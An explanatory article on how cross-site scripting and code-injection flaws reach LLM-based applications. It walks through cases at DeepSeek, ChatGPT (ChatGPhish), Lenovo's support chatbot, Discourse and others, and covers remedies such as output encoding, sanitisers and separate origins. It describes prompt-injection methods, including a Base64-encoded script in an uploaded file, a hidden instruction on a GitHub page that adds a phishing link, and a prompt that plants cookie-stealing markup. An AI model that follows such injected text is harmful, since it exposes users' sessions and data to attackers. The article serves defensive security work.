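# Cross-site scripting and remote-access malicious code as attacks on LLM-based applications

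## How web attacks pass through a language model

Cross-site scripting (XSS) is a flaw in a website that lets an attacker's script run in another person's browser as if it came from the site. Remote code execution (RCE) is a flaw that lets an attacker run code of their choice on someone else's machine. Both flaws are older than large language models (LLMs), and programmers have long known the standard remedies, but both have returned in LLM-based applications. These applications send text to an LLM and use the reply. They include support chatbots and agents. In an agent, the model chooses and calls tools such as a shell, a browser or a database.

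An LLM-based application collects text from users, documents and web pages, passes it through the model, and displays the reply or hands it to another program. If the developers trust the reply because it came from their own model, a stranger's text can end up being run as code.

### How a browser tells text from script

A browser receives a web page as a single string of characters. HTML marks the page's structure with tags in angle brackets. For example, `<b>` starts bold text, `</b>` ends it, and `<script>` marks the start of program code, usually JavaScript. Some attributes of ordinary tags can also contain script. The browser relies only on this markup to tell text from code. The page doesn't record who wrote each part, so if a shop includes a customer's comment in a page and the comment contains a script, the browser runs that script along with the shop's own.

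The script's access then depends on its origin, the combination of scheme, host and port that a browser uses to decide which pages may read each other's data. The same host over HTTP and over HTTPS counts as two origins, and so do a company's main site and its support subdomain. *CWE-79*, the XSS entry in a catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, explains that this rule is meant to stop one site from reading or changing the contents of an unrelated one. An XSS attack gets around the rule without breaking it, because the script arrives inside the trusted page and so has that page's origin and the access that comes with it.

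A script injected through cross-site scripting can usually access the victim's session. A site recognises a logged-in user by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with every request, and a script that can read the cookie can send it to the attacker. Developers can hide the cookie from scripts with the HttpOnly setting, but MITRE classes this only as an additional layer of defence. The script can also send requests that the site treats as the user's own. If the victim is an administrator, the attacker gets an administrator's powers.

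The *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet*, from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), calls "cross-site scripting" a misnomer left over from early attacks that stole data across sites. The term now covers injecting almost any content into a page.

MITRE's catalogue divides XSS by the route the script takes. In reflected XSS, the server copies text from a request straight into the response, so the attacker has to get the victim to send that request, typically by clicking a prepared link. In stored XSS, the application saves the text in a database, message board or log and later includes it in a page, perhaps for someone who has never dealt with the attacker. DOM-based XSS happens in the browser, when the page's own script writes text into the document object model (DOM), the browser's working copy of the page, through an operation that reads the text as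 HTML.

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes how reflected, stored and DOM-based XSS can occur in LLM-based applications. In reflected XSS, the chat page immediately shows a reply containing malicious script. In stored XSS, the application saves the reply in a ticket, report or chat history and later shows it to another user. DOM-based XSS occurs when the page's own script inserts the reply unsafely. These categories overlap in practice because chat pages often use script to insert both new and saved replies. When judging the damage, whose browser shows the reply matters more than the category, since a user who gets a chatbot to send script only to their own browser has not yet attacked anyone.

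### Code that runs outside the browser

A browser confines a script to the page's origin, but a server program that runs untrusted text as code may have no such limit. MITRE's *CWE-94*, the entry on code injection, gives the example of a Python program that asks for a list of numbers and adds them up. The programmer passes the typed text to `eval`, which evaluates it as Python code, because this is a quick way to turn "1, 2" into a list. If the user types "1, 1+1", the program works out 1+1, which means that it is running the user's text as code. It would also run a command to delete files. The safe version converts each item to an integer and reports an error if an item is "1+1".

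A flaw of this kind is called remote code execution (RCE) when an attacker can reach it remotely. People easily confuse RCE with remote-access code, which is malicious code that gives an attacker continuing control of a machine. Examples include a backdoor, which is a hidden way back in, and a reverse shell, which is a program on the victim's machine that connects out to the attacker and accepts commands. An attacker may install remote-access code through an RCE flaw, but either can occur without the other. An intruder can use an RCE flaw once to copy a password and leave nothing behind, and a backdoor can arrive in an email attachment that somebody opens.

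Whether a model will write malware on request is a separate problem, in which the model's refusal is the safeguard. In the attacks described here, the harm comes from software that runs text it should only have displayed or stored. Even a model that refuses every request for malware might not prevent an attack on an application with an RCE flaw, because the text that triggers the flaw may look as harmless as "1+1".

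### From source to sink

Security engineers describe injection flaws in terms of sources and sinks. A source is the point where untrusted text enters a program. A sink is an operation that becomes dangerous if that text reaches it, such as `eval` or the step that writes text into a page as HTML. Finding injection flaws largely means finding paths from sources to sinks.

An LLM-based application takes in text from the user, or from a document, web page or database record that it fetches. It adds this text to its own instructions and sends the result to the model as a prompt. The application then passes the model's reply to another program, and what an attacker could gain depends on which program receives it. A browser may run the reply as script, and a template engine, which fills values into pages or emails on the server, may evaluate it as a template. A Python interpreter may execute it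 as code, and a shell, the program that runs typed commands, may run it as a command.

An attacker can steer a model's output through prompt injection, which is text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in a document, web page or record that the model reads while working for someone else. The victim may do nothing more than ask for a summary.

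Programmers solved a similar problem for databases with the parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's values separately so that the database never treats a value as a command. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells testing tools, OWASP concedes that there is no clean equivalent for preventing prompt injection. The developer's instructions, the user's message and the fetched documents all reach the model in a single stream of tokens (word fragments), and nothing enforces a boundary between them. A developer therefore cannot count on keeping an attacker's influence out of the reply, and the dependable place to intervene is after the model produces the reply and before it reaches a sink.

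### One pair of bold tags

Suppose a student asks a tutoring chatbot how to make the word "hello" bold on a web page. The question contains no angle brackets, but the model correctly answers `<b>hello</b>`. If the application inserts this reply into the page without escaping it, the browser treats the tags as markup, and the student sees a bold "hello" without the tags. The missing tags make the answer useless. They also show that the application passes the model's text to the browser as live HTML, even though nobody has attacked it.

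Output encoding rewrites special characters so that the receiving program treats text as data, not code. An application that encodes for HTML turns the reply into `&lt;b&gt;hello&lt;/b&gt;`. The browser displays `&lt;` and `&gt;` as angle brackets instead of treating them as part of a tag, so the student sees the answer as the model wrote it. A script tag would also appear as text on the screen, and the script would not run.

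A chatbot's designers often want bold type, lists and links in its answers, but encoding would show the reader raw tags. They need a sanitiser, a program that removes dangerous parts of HTML and keeps the rest. A sanitiser that permits bold type would let the student's tags through as live markup and strip a script. Flavio Copes' *Cross Site Scripting (XSS) tutorial* recommends a maintained sanitiser with a strict list of permitted elements. It warns against writing one's own with pattern-matching rules, because HTML has too many contexts and edge cases, and against editing the markup after cleaning it, which can make it unsafe again. People keep finding ways past sanitisers, so the tool needs updates. Encoding is less work for the developer and is the better choice where plain text is enough. "Safe sinks", the term in MITRE's *MID 071* for places in a page that always treat a value as text,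 are better still.

A bold word on the screen proves that the reply reached the browser as markup, but not that a script in the reply would run. A sanitiser may have allowed the bold tags on purpose while removing scripts. The site may also send a Content Security Policy (CSP), which limits which scripts the browser may run and which addresses the page may contact, and this might block a script that reached the page.

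The right encoding depends on where the text will appear. The HTML codes above work in the body of a page, but text inside a web address, a style sheet or a block of JavaScript needs other rules. MITRE calls proper encoding, escaping and quoting the most effective solution to XSS and regards input checks as a supplement, partly because encoding still protects a site whose developers forgot to check one field in a hundred. Input checks also handle some harmless text badly, such as the heart that people type in chats, "<3", which is MITRE's example. A filter that rejects or strips the angle bracket spoils the message, and a filter that lets it through leaves a special character that still has to be handled, whereas encoding displays the heart correctly.

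### What the catalogues call it

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines the risk as "insufficient validation, sanitization, and handling of the outputs" of a model before they pass to other components. It covers how an application uses a reply, not whether the reply is true. The consequences it lists range from XSS in browsers to remote code execution on servers, and they get worse if the model has more privileges than its users or if the application is open to indirect prompt injection. OWASP recommends treating the model like any other user and checking what it sends, encoding output for each context, using parameterised queries and setting a strict CSP.

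The "05" in the name is an outdated rank. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list on August 3, which ranks improper output handling tenth, as LLM10:2026. It ranked second in 2023. The drop is little evidence that the flaw has become rarer, because the ranking is based mostly on opinion. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Invicti, practitioners' votes made up three quarters of the ranking, and a record of 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, made up the rest. Invicti attributes the fall to the growing urgency of the other risks and notes that the entry now covers more, including terminals that act on control codes in a model's output and chat windows that can leak data by automatically fetching links from a reply.

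In the same exercise, prompt injection came first in the vote but would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", meaning that teams defend against prompt injection hard enough to keep clean exploits out of the public databases. That may be right, but it may also be because databases tend to file an incident under the flaw that did the damage, which is often an older flaw with an established name.

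MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) gives some support to this reading. The catalogue numbers kinds of weakness, whereas a CVE number identifies one vulnerability in one product. The table shows the CWE entries that match the four destinations of a model's reply, each with a harmless test that would reveal the flaw.

| Where the reply goes | Harmless test text | Sign that the program runs it | MITRE's class |
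|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | A pair of bold tags | The word appears in bold and the tags vanish | CWE-79, cross-site scripting |
| Template engine | A template expression that adds two numbers | The finished page shows the total | CWE-1336, a special case of CWE-94 |
| Interpreter | A sum in place of a number | The program works out the sum | CWE-94, code injection |
| Shell | A second command that prints a word | The word appears in the output | CWE-78, operating-system command injection |

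CWE-502 is a related weakness, though it need not involve a model's reply. MITRE uses it for programs that deserialise untrusted data without checking it enough. Deserialising means rebuilding objects from a saved file or a message. A model's own file can introduce this flaw, because pickle, a Python format common for model weights, can run code when loaded. OpenSSF's *CWE-502*, guidance from an open-source security foundation, recommends that programmers use pickle only when no text-based format will work.

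MITRE's *CWE-1426*, an entry specific to generative AI that a working group wrote in the summer of 2024, describes a product that fails to validate a model's output against its security, content or privacy policy. MITRE discourages analysts from using the entry for real vulnerabilities because people often misinterpret it and MITRE may still change it substantially. It recommends older classes instead. Code injection applies when a program feeds model output to something that executes code, and CWE-116, improper encoding, applies when the program should have encoded the output and did not. MITRE also notes that many vulnerabilities reported as prompt injection look like ordinary injection, except that the input comes from a model and not directly from the attacker. It compares them to second-order SQL injection, in which hostile text sits harmlessly in a database until a later query uses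 it.

Analysts have evidently followed the advice. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists three vulnerabilities, while the database's page for XSS, *Improper Neutralization of Input During Web Page Generation ('Cross-site Scripting')*, lists 67,669. These counts don't measure how common LLM-related flaws are, because any number of those flaws may be listed under XSS.

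### Does the model create the flaw?

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian generalize MITRE's observation. They define LLM-mediated web attacks as those in which an LLM-integrated application transforms an attacker's input and the result then reaches a traditional sink. They argue that the model carries the attacker's influence to a component that trusts its output, and usually does not create the vulnerability itself. When the model has tools, it can also act as a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate powers on behalf of someone who lacks them.

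One way to check the claim is to ask whether the sink would still be unsafe without the model. In most of the paper's examples it would. One application passed the model's replies directly to Jinja2, a Python template engine, to evaluate as templates, which would have been dangerous with any text from an untrusted person. Similarly, in MITRE's own example under CWE-1426, a graphical interface for ChatGPT checked the model's input but not its output, which resulted in plain XSS. The paper's evidence is uneven, though. Five of its eight kinds of attack rest on earlier research or public reports, and the other three were constructed by analogy.

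A language model can give an attacker access to a flaw they could not otherwise reach. Researchers at Snyk Labs, part of a security company, examined a server that lets coding assistants run commands for Amazon's cloud service. The server would also run an extra command appended to a legitimate one. This is ordinary command injection and does not depend on the model. But developers often run such servers on their own machines, where outsiders cannot connect to them. An attacker could instead plant an instruction in a shared code file and wait for a developer to show the file to the assistant, which would then add the extra command to its next request.

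A model can also change text as it passes through, which defeats a filter placed in front of the model. A request may contain encoded text that the filter doesn't flag, and the model can decode it. The model can also rephrase its input, as the tutoring chatbot did when it turned a question with no angle brackets into an answer with four. It can even place an opening tag from one record next to a closing tag from another, when neither record looked like complete markup. A conventional program can make the same changes, but only where a programmer has written code for them, which a reviewer can find. A model will make them in response to requests in ordinary language, and no reviewer can list those requests in advance.

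When the same researchers tried one set of attacks on seven models behind a single test application, some models complied nearly every time and others never did. Passing a test with one model is therefore weak evidence that an application will resist the same attacks with another supplier's model, even if its code hasn't changed.

*Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a survey of web security and LLMs by Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), makes the stronger claim that models "propagate and amplify" old web vulnerabilities. If amplifying means that more people can reach a flaw, with less skill and past more filters, then the Amazon example and the tutoring chatbot both support the claim. In that sense, it is closer to the earlier position than it sounds, because the flaw is still in the sink.

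Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian are right to qualify their claim with "usually", because in some applications the sink exists because of the model. A parameterised query protects a database because a programmer fixed the command beforehand and only the values vary. If the model writes the whole query, there is no fixed command, and they acknowledge that this usual remedy is then insufficient. One of the examples under CWE-94 is a mathematics component in an LLM framework that turned users' questions into Python and ran it. Few developers would have let strangers submit Python through a public website, but with a model writing the code, much the same arrangement looked like a convenient way to answer sums. The decision was still the developer's, but the feature could not have been built without a model.

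The right defence depends on whether the model's reply is meant to be read or run. If it is meant to be read, encoding or sanitising it removes the vulnerability whatever the model writes, which is why Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian rank controls in the application's own code above instructions in the prompt. If the application is meant to run what the model writes, encoding would stop the code from working. The developer has to limit what the code can access, using a read-only database account, a list of permitted operations, or a sandbox, which separates the running code from the rest of the machine. MITRE cautions that a sandbox may protect the operating system but leave the rest of the application exposed.

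## DeepSeek's chat page, 2024: a model's answer runs as script

In late 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that the chat page of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek would run script contained in its chatbot's replies. *DeepSeek AI*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes the first test. Shortly after DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1-Lite, Rehberger asked the chatbot, in one sentence, for a bulleted list of the strings on a cross-site scripting (XSS) cheat sheet and nothing else. Testers type such strings into a site's forms to see whether any of them runs. The model wrote the list, and the browser ran script from the answer.

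The model wrote the markup, as Rehberger had typed none. As with the tutoring chatbot's bold "hello", the answer was correct and the page inserted it as live HTML. One of the strings that worked used an iframe, a tag that embeds one page inside another. An iframe's address can hold script instead of a web address, and the browser then runs that script with the surrounding page's origin. The list also showed, as the bold tags could not, that no sanitiser or Content Security Policy on the page was strict enough to stop every script.

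### From a text file to an account

Rehberger had so far attacked only his own account, which he calls "less interesting". Attacking another user would require indirect prompt injection. DeepSeek let users upload documents for analysis, so an attacker could put a malicious prompt in a document and wait for someone to upload it.

Rehberger then looked for data worth stealing and found, using the browser's developer tools, that the site needed only one value, named userToken, to recognise a logged-in user. The page kept this token in local storage, which the browser maintains separately for each origin, in this case chat.deepseek.com. Local storage has no equivalent of the HttpOnly setting, which can hide cookies from scripts, so any script running with the page's origin can read the token. Anyone who has a copy can send it to DeepSeek's servers and use the account without knowing the password.

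Plain script in the document might not have got through, because many sites have a web application firewall, a filter that blocks requests resembling known attacks, and many models refuse to repeat an obvious attack string. Rehberger therefore wrote the script in Base64, a standard way to represent data using letters, digits and a few symbols. In Base64, the harmless `<b>hello</b>` becomes `PGI+aGVsbG88L2I+`, which contains no complete tag, so a browser displays it as a meaningless word. The text file told the model to decode the string and write only the result, without code formatting, because chat pages normally show formatted code as text rather than run it.

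The model followed the instructions in the file. Its reply was now ordinary markup, which the page inserted as HTML. The browser then ran the script, which showed the token and the cookies in a pop-up window. A filter on the uploaded file would have found no tags, but encoding the reply would have stopped the attack.

Rehberger could not find a channel for security reports, so he used the "Contact Us" feature in the app. DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day later, after a few messages. Vumetric's *Researchers Uncover Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities in DeepSeek and Claude AI* (2024), a digest of a news story from 9 December, calls the flaw "now-patched". Rehberger does not describe the fix, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek changed the page or only the model's behaviour.

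### Who is the victim?

Someone who asks a chatbot for test strings and gets a pop-up has attacked their own session, which security teams call self-XSS. A Packt textbook explains that self-XSS relies on persuading victims to run the code themselves, so most bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, exclude it. Google's *Do-it-yourself XSS* describes a steady stream of reports from people who have edited a page in their own browser and made a pop-up appear. Google doesn't count these as bugs, because a web application can't stop users from pasting code into their browser's developer tools. The rules of Google's reward programme also give the example of a flaw in Google Maps that works only if the victim types in the script by hand and then double-clicks an error message, and a report of such a flaw may well earn nothing.

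Rehberger's first test is a poor fit for this category. DeepSeek could have prevented it, and the same faulty code later exposed the token. The first test lacked only a way for a stranger to exploit the flaw. Google advises bug reporters who are in doubt to list the steps an attacker would take to reach another user's data. At DeepSeek, the attacker would have to get a victim to upload the file, the model would have to follow the instruction in it, the page would have to run the reply, and the script would have to send the token to the attacker. Rehberger demonstrated the two middle steps and left out the last, which he said would be easy to add.

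The first step, getting someone to upload the text, may be the hardest. Rehberger's printed text is just an instruction and a line of gibberish, which few people would upload for analysis. A real attacker would probably hide it in a longer document, where the model might overlook it or surround the decoded text with a summary. Rehberger did not test this. Still, asking a chatbot about someone else's document is far more common than pasting code into developer tools.

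Self-XSS can also become an attack on someone else without a model. *Weaponizing self-xss*, from the security testing company NetSPI, describes how an attacker can do this with cross-site request forgery (CSRF). The attacker's website makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. If that request saves a script in the visitor's own profile, the visitor never has to type it. In another version, the attacker's site logs the visitor out and then into an account where the attacker has already saved the script. LLM-based applications add other routes. In later cases, a support chatbot's saved answer reached the company's staff, and strangers' payment references reached a bank customer's assistant.

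### Script on a separate preview domain

Another report of XSS at DeepSeek, MITRE's *CVE-2025-26210* (2025), entered the public databases in September 2025. It describes script running on run-html-chat.deepseeksvc.com, a separate domain for previewing web pages the model has written. MITRE tags the record "disputed" and notes that some third parties consider this intended behaviour.

According to the history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-26210* (2025), the first version of the entry, dated 3 September, stated that a remote attacker could "execute arbitrary code via unspecified input fields" and had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Two days later the description named the preview domain and mentioned the dispute. On 8 September the score fell to 8.8 because the new rating reflected that the attack requires some action by the victim.

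A user who asks a chatbot for a small game or a calculator wants to try it, so the preview has to run the model's code, and encoding the output would prevent that. The developer can instead put the generated page on another origin. The browser then stops scripts in the preview from reading the chat page or the local storage of chat.deepseek.com, so Rehberger's script could not have read the user's conversations or the token there.

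Google has long used this arrangement for untrusted files and pages, most famously on googleusercontent.com. *XSS in sandbox domains* states that Google won't file a bug for script on such a domain unless the reporter can describe an attack that reaches sensitive user data. Google's reward table offers $20,000 for XSS on its most sensitive domains and $200 in the category that includes sandboxed applications. A pop-up showing the number 1 looks the same on a sensitive domain as on a sandbox domain, so in *When reporting XSS, don't use alert(1)*, Google asks testers to make the pop-up show the domain instead.

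By Google's standard, the CVE record does not establish a vulnerability. It identifies where the script ran but not what the script could reach. The score of 8.8 is based on a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, which nothing in the description supports. The third parties' objection therefore looks sound, though DeepSeek could still have a real flaw if the preview page could obtain the user's data. The record does not include DeepSeek's position.

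A separate origin leaves several other risks in place:

- **Data in the generated page.** If a user asks for a chart of salaries, the salaries are part of the page, and a malicious script there can read them. A CSP can limit where the script sends them.
- **Deception.** A generated page can display a false login form. If the preview appears inside the chat window, the user may not notice that the form belongs to another domain.
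- **Other generated pages.** If every preview has the same origin, a script in one can read what another has saved in the same browser.

Google's security blog (2023) recommends giving each piece of untrusted content its own randomly named subdomain. The main application fetches the content and passes it to the isolated page as a message. A simpler method is a CSP sandbox, a setting that makes the browser treat a page as having its own origin. Google considers this probably enough for developers who are not worried about attacks on the browser's internals, such as Spectre, in which a script deduces data from memory it should not be able to read.

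Vulnerability databases don't always distinguish between a script that runs in a site's own origin and one that runs in a separate origin, so an XSS entry may mean only that a script ran. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-50733* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, concerns NextChat, a chat interface that showed model-written HTML in an iframe with permission to run scripts. INCIBE classes the flaw as XSS, but an iframe sandbox that grants only that permission gives the page a separate origin. The script could have read the chat's data directly only if the developers had also let the frame keep the site's origin, and INCIBE's description doesn't mention that permission.

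### Links and images without script

In May 2026 the security company Permiso published *ChatGPhish*, which describes an attack on ChatGPT that needed no script. The attack used Markdown, a plain-text notation in which chatbots write headings, links and images, and which the chat page converts into HTML. Permiso's researchers added text to the description page of a software project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In it they instructed any model summarising the page to give the normal summary first, then a notice that a new device had joined the user's account, with a link. They opened the page in Firefox and asked ChatGPT for a summary through the browser's menu. ChatGPT summarised the project correctly and then added the false notice, with a live link to an address the researchers had chosen.

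In a second version, the notice contained an image of a QR code. A user who scans it opens the address on a phone, which bypasses the desktop browser's link previews and blocklists, as well as any password manager there that would detect the wrong domain. A third version used an image to track the reader. ChatGPT's page loaded images automatically, so the browser sent a request to the researchers' server each time it displayed the answer. Permiso says this reveals the victim's IP address, browser type and the time of the answer. The attack also worked from an ordinary web page that the researchers hosted.

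Permiso's report shows no script running in ChatGPT. Permiso mentioned XSS in the title it first submitted to OpenAI, but two days later revised the title to refer to "Cross-Origin Data Leakage and Phishing". The revised wording is closer to the evidence, although "data leakage" here means the details a browser sends with any image request. The researchers did not obtain a login token or any of the user's conversation. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) says the issue "does not compromise ChatGPT itself", which is right if it means that the attacker cannot access the account unless the user falls for the message.

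Permiso's timeline is the main record of how OpenAI responded. Permiso submitted its report through the bug bounty company Bugcrowd on 29 April 2026, and OpenAI marked it "Not Reproducible" the next day for lack of detail. Permiso sent a revised version on 1 May. OpenAI first classed it as "Not Applicable" and later as a duplicate of an earlier report, which suggests that OpenAI already knew of the problem but doesn't show whether it considered it a vulnerability. Permiso asked for further discussion on 7 May and published on 29 May. Expert Insights asked OpenAI for comment for its article *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (2026) but printed no reply, and eWeek saw no sign of a fix at the end of May.

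The usual remedies for XSS would do little against ChatGPhish, which is not XSS. The chat page is supposed to turn Markdown into links, and a sanitiser that permits links would let the attacker's link through. Permiso complains that the user cannot tell which parts of the answer came from the web page. A developer could label links with their source, show the full address, and load images only from approved hosts. Restricting image hosts would stop both the tracking and the QR code, but not the false notice.

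Criminals have since exploited people's trust in ChatGPT's website to install remote-access malware. *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* (Palmer, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Huntress discovered, which targeted people who searched for ChatGPT on Google. A RAT is a remote access trojan, and ClickFix is a trick that uses a fake error message or security check to persuade people to run a command themselves. According to *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026), the attackers used ChatGPT's custom chatbot feature to create a chatbot called "Plus 5.6" on the real site. It sent users to a fake security check elsewhere, which told them to run a Windows command. The command could install malware with access to files, the screen, the webcam and the microphone, none of which a script confined to ChatGPT's origin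 could access by default.

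## Lenovo's support chatbot, 2025: a stored answer reaches the staff

An attacker could reach another DeepSeek user only by getting that user to upload a prepared document. A customer support chat removes this obstacle because staff routinely open strangers' conversations. In August 2025 the news site Cybernews reported that its researchers had found an XSS flaw in Lena, Lenovo's website support chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. According to Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025), one prompt of about 400 characters made Lena write a reply containing script. Lenovo's server saved the reply with the conversation, and the script ran again in the browser of anyone who opened that conversation, including a support worker who took over the chat.

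### How the prompt worked

The prompt began with an ordinary question about a laptop's specifications, followed by a request for the answer as HTML, JSON (a text format for structured data) and plain text, in the order Lenovo's server required. The third part was an instruction to include an image whose address did not exist. HTML lets a page attach a script to an image, which the browser runs if the image fails to load. This script sent the reader's cookies to a server the attacker chose. The last part of the prompt was an insistent claim that the customer needed the image to make a decision.

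Cybernews attributes the model's compliance to "people-pleasing". The instructions about format probably mattered more, because they made the model output the markup in a form that the browser would treat as HTML. In Cybernews's step-by-step account, the code runs in the browser, but at one point Cybernews also writes that the web server executed it, which would make this remote code execution (RCE).

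In the attacker's browser, the script could steal only the attacker's own cookies. The attacker would then ask to speak to a human. The support worker's browser would load the saved conversation, fail to load the image and run the script, which could then steal the worker's cookies. Testers call this blind XSS, meaning stored XSS that runs on a page the attacker cannot see. The attacker learns that it worked only when the script contacts a server they control. A tester can check for the same flaw harmlessly with a script that reports only the page's address.

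Lenovo had evidently not set HttpOnly on the cookies the researchers captured. Even if it had, the script could have sent requests as the support worker as long as the page stayed open.

### What Cybernews demonstrated

The researchers captured session cookies when the conversation opened, and they state that transferring the chat to a human yields that person's cookies as well. They say a stolen cookie could be used to log in to the support system, but do not report doing this. They describe access to other customers' chats only as "potentially" possible. They also thought it might be possible to run system commands, install backdoors and move to other computers on Lenovo's network, but wrote, "We didn't attempt any of this".

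Some press coverage blurred these distinctions. TechRadar's *Lenovo's Lena AI chatbot could be turned into a secret hacker* reports that the researchers obtained support workers' cookies, "essentially taking over their accounts" and accessing sensitive data. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025) lists backdoors beside cookie theft, as though the two were equally well supported. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025), includes "execution of malicious code" among the things the flaw enabled. That is true of script in a browser, but a reader could easily take it to mean RCE.

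To turn a stolen cookie into a backdoor, the attacker would have to get beyond the web page, which would take a second flaw in the browser or the support system, or a support worker willing to install something. Cybernews also mentions pop-ups that prompt staff to download a fake update, which seem the likelier way to get remote-access code onto a company machine.

The login step, at least, has worked elsewhere. The security company Quarkslab describes an attack on a customer's live system, recreated for publication as a fictional medical assistant. Its testers started with a low-privileged account and got the model to write a reply that ran script in their own conversation. The session cookie lacked the HttpOnly flag, so scripts could read it. Each conversation had a predictable web address, and the server never checked whether the person requesting a conversation owned it. The testers could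 therefore send an administrator the link to theirs, and one click gave them the administrator's session and control of the platform. An attack on Lenovo's support chat would not have needed a link, because the transfer to a human agent delivered the conversation to that agent.

Lenovo told Cybernews that it had "promptly assessed the risk and implemented corrective actions", and thanked the researchers for letting it deploy a solution "without putting our customers at risk". The statement confirms an XSS vulnerability in the chatbot but does not describe the fix. Adversa AI's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Incident* (2025) dates the patch to August 2025. CPO Magazine's *Researchers Able to Abuse Lenovo’s “People-Pleasing” AI Chatbot* notes that it is unclear whether anyone exploited the flaw before then.

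### Discourse: the moderators' queue

The same flaw as in Lenovo's chatbot, Lena, has also appeared in software that many organisations install, including Discourse, an open-source platform for discussion forums. A Discourse forum can use a model to read posts and pick out the ones that need attention. Depending on the settings, the software then sends those posts to a review queue for staff, and may also hide or delete them and silence their authors, according to Discourse's documentation.

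GCVE's *Discourse has Stored XSS in AI Triage Automation* (2026), the public record of CVE-2026-27740, reports that the review queue displayed the model's raw reply using `htmlSafe`, a function that marks text as trusted HTML and so switches off the usual encoding. An attacker could write a post instructing the model to include a script in its reply. If the model complied, the script would run when a moderator or administrator viewed the flagged post. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-27740*, an AI-generated page from the security company, adds that Discourse saved the reply as part of the reason for the flag. It also reproduces the central lines of the patch, which HTML-encode the reply before inserting it into the message for the staff.

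This is a purer case of blind XSS than Lenovo's, because the attacker sees neither the queue nor the model's reply. Anyone can install Discourse and test the attack on a private copy, but the target forum may use a different model or different instructions. That uncertainty may partly explain why CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, judged that attackers could not easily automate the attack. CISA assessed the flaw on 20 March 2026, the day after publication, and recorded no known exploitation.

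### New API: a request for a script

New API is a gateway, a program through which an organisation reaches models from several suppliers. It has a "playground", a chat page for trying the models out. The maintainers' advisory for CVE-2026-25802, *New API has Potential XSS in its MarkdownRenderer component* (GitHub, 2026), demonstrates the flaw with a one-sentence prompt in Chinese asking for a script that opens Google's home page. The model replied with a complete web page and explanations. To preview that web page, the playground inserted the model's HTML directly into its own page, so the script ran and took the browser to Google.

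The rendering step failed in a component that used `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`, a feature of the React web programming library. React normally encodes text, and the feature is named to warn developers that it turns this protection off. New API also saved the chat, so the script ran again each time the user reopened it. According to the advisory, users may find the problem hard to get rid of, presumably because the browser leaves the page before they can delete the conversation.

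In this demonstration, the person who asked for the script is also the viewer, so the attack resembles Rehberger's first test on DeepSeek. The maintainers expect harm mainly if someone alters the model's service to send unintended code. This could realistically happen with a gateway, because its replies come from other companies' servers, but the advisory does not show an attack on a second person. OSV's *New API has Potential XSS in its MarkdownRenderer component* still lists a severity of 7.6 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gives Discourse's flaw 6.1 on the same version of the scale. The scores are a poor guide to which flaw an operator should worry about first, because the Discourse record has a plausible attacker and a privileged victim.

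### An editor's "Proposed changes" panel

The third example comes from the security company Securitum's test of an unnamed client's web application. *The Hidden Risk of Corporate AI Models* (Hensitskyi, 2026) describes an editor with a built-in AI agent that suggested revisions. The editor safely displayed a script as plain text. But when Hensitskyi asked the agent to reuse that text as code, the agent wrote live markup, which the application stored and showed in a panel headed "Proposed changes". The script then ran in the panel and sent the user's session identifier to an outside server.

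The agent refused direct requests to insert script but complied after a series of more neutral ones. This supports Hensitskyi's conclusion that a model's own refusals are not a sufficient safeguard. The evidence for an attack on another user is weaker. Hensitskyi suggests that an attacker could persuade someone to paste a prepared text into the editor, but in the steps described, the tester wrote the prompts. A pasted text would have to work in a single message, whereas the tester needed several.

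### ChatterMate: did the model take part?

A chat product can also have stored XSS that doesn't involve its model's output. ChatterMate is a no-code chatbot framework. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24399 Detail* (2026), versions up to 1.0.8 ran malicious HTML and JavaScript "when supplied as chat input", and the script could read cookies and the tokens in local storage. GCVE's *ChatterMate has Stored Cross-Site Scripting (XSS) via Chatbot Input Execution* (2026) gives the same description, and neither entry mentions a reply from the model.

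The most natural reading is that ChatterMate displayed the user's own message as HTML. If so, the attack would have worked with the model switched off, and CVE-2026-24399 is an ordinary web flaw in a chatbot. But both entries describe "the chatbot" as accepting and executing the input, which could also mean that the model repeated the message in its answer. The entries therefore do not establish whether the model played any part. GitLab's *CVE-2026-30048* (2026) describes a similar flaw in another chat product more clearly. The NotChatbot WebChat widget saved users' input without properly sanitising it and ran it when the chat history reloaded.

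A pair of bold tags would usually show where the flaw is. If the user's own message appears in bold, the page is treating input as markup, and if only the chatbot's reply does, the page is mishandling the model's output. A developer needs to test both, because encoding the user's messages doesn't protect against markup in the replies.

The two published severity scores for ChatterMate's flaw also depend heavily on assumptions. GitHub, which issued the CVE, scored the flaw 9.3, assuming that an attacker needs no account and can seriously damage confidentiality and integrity. NVD scored it 5.4, assuming that the attacker needs a basic account and can do only limited damage.

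### Why cleaning the user's message is not enough

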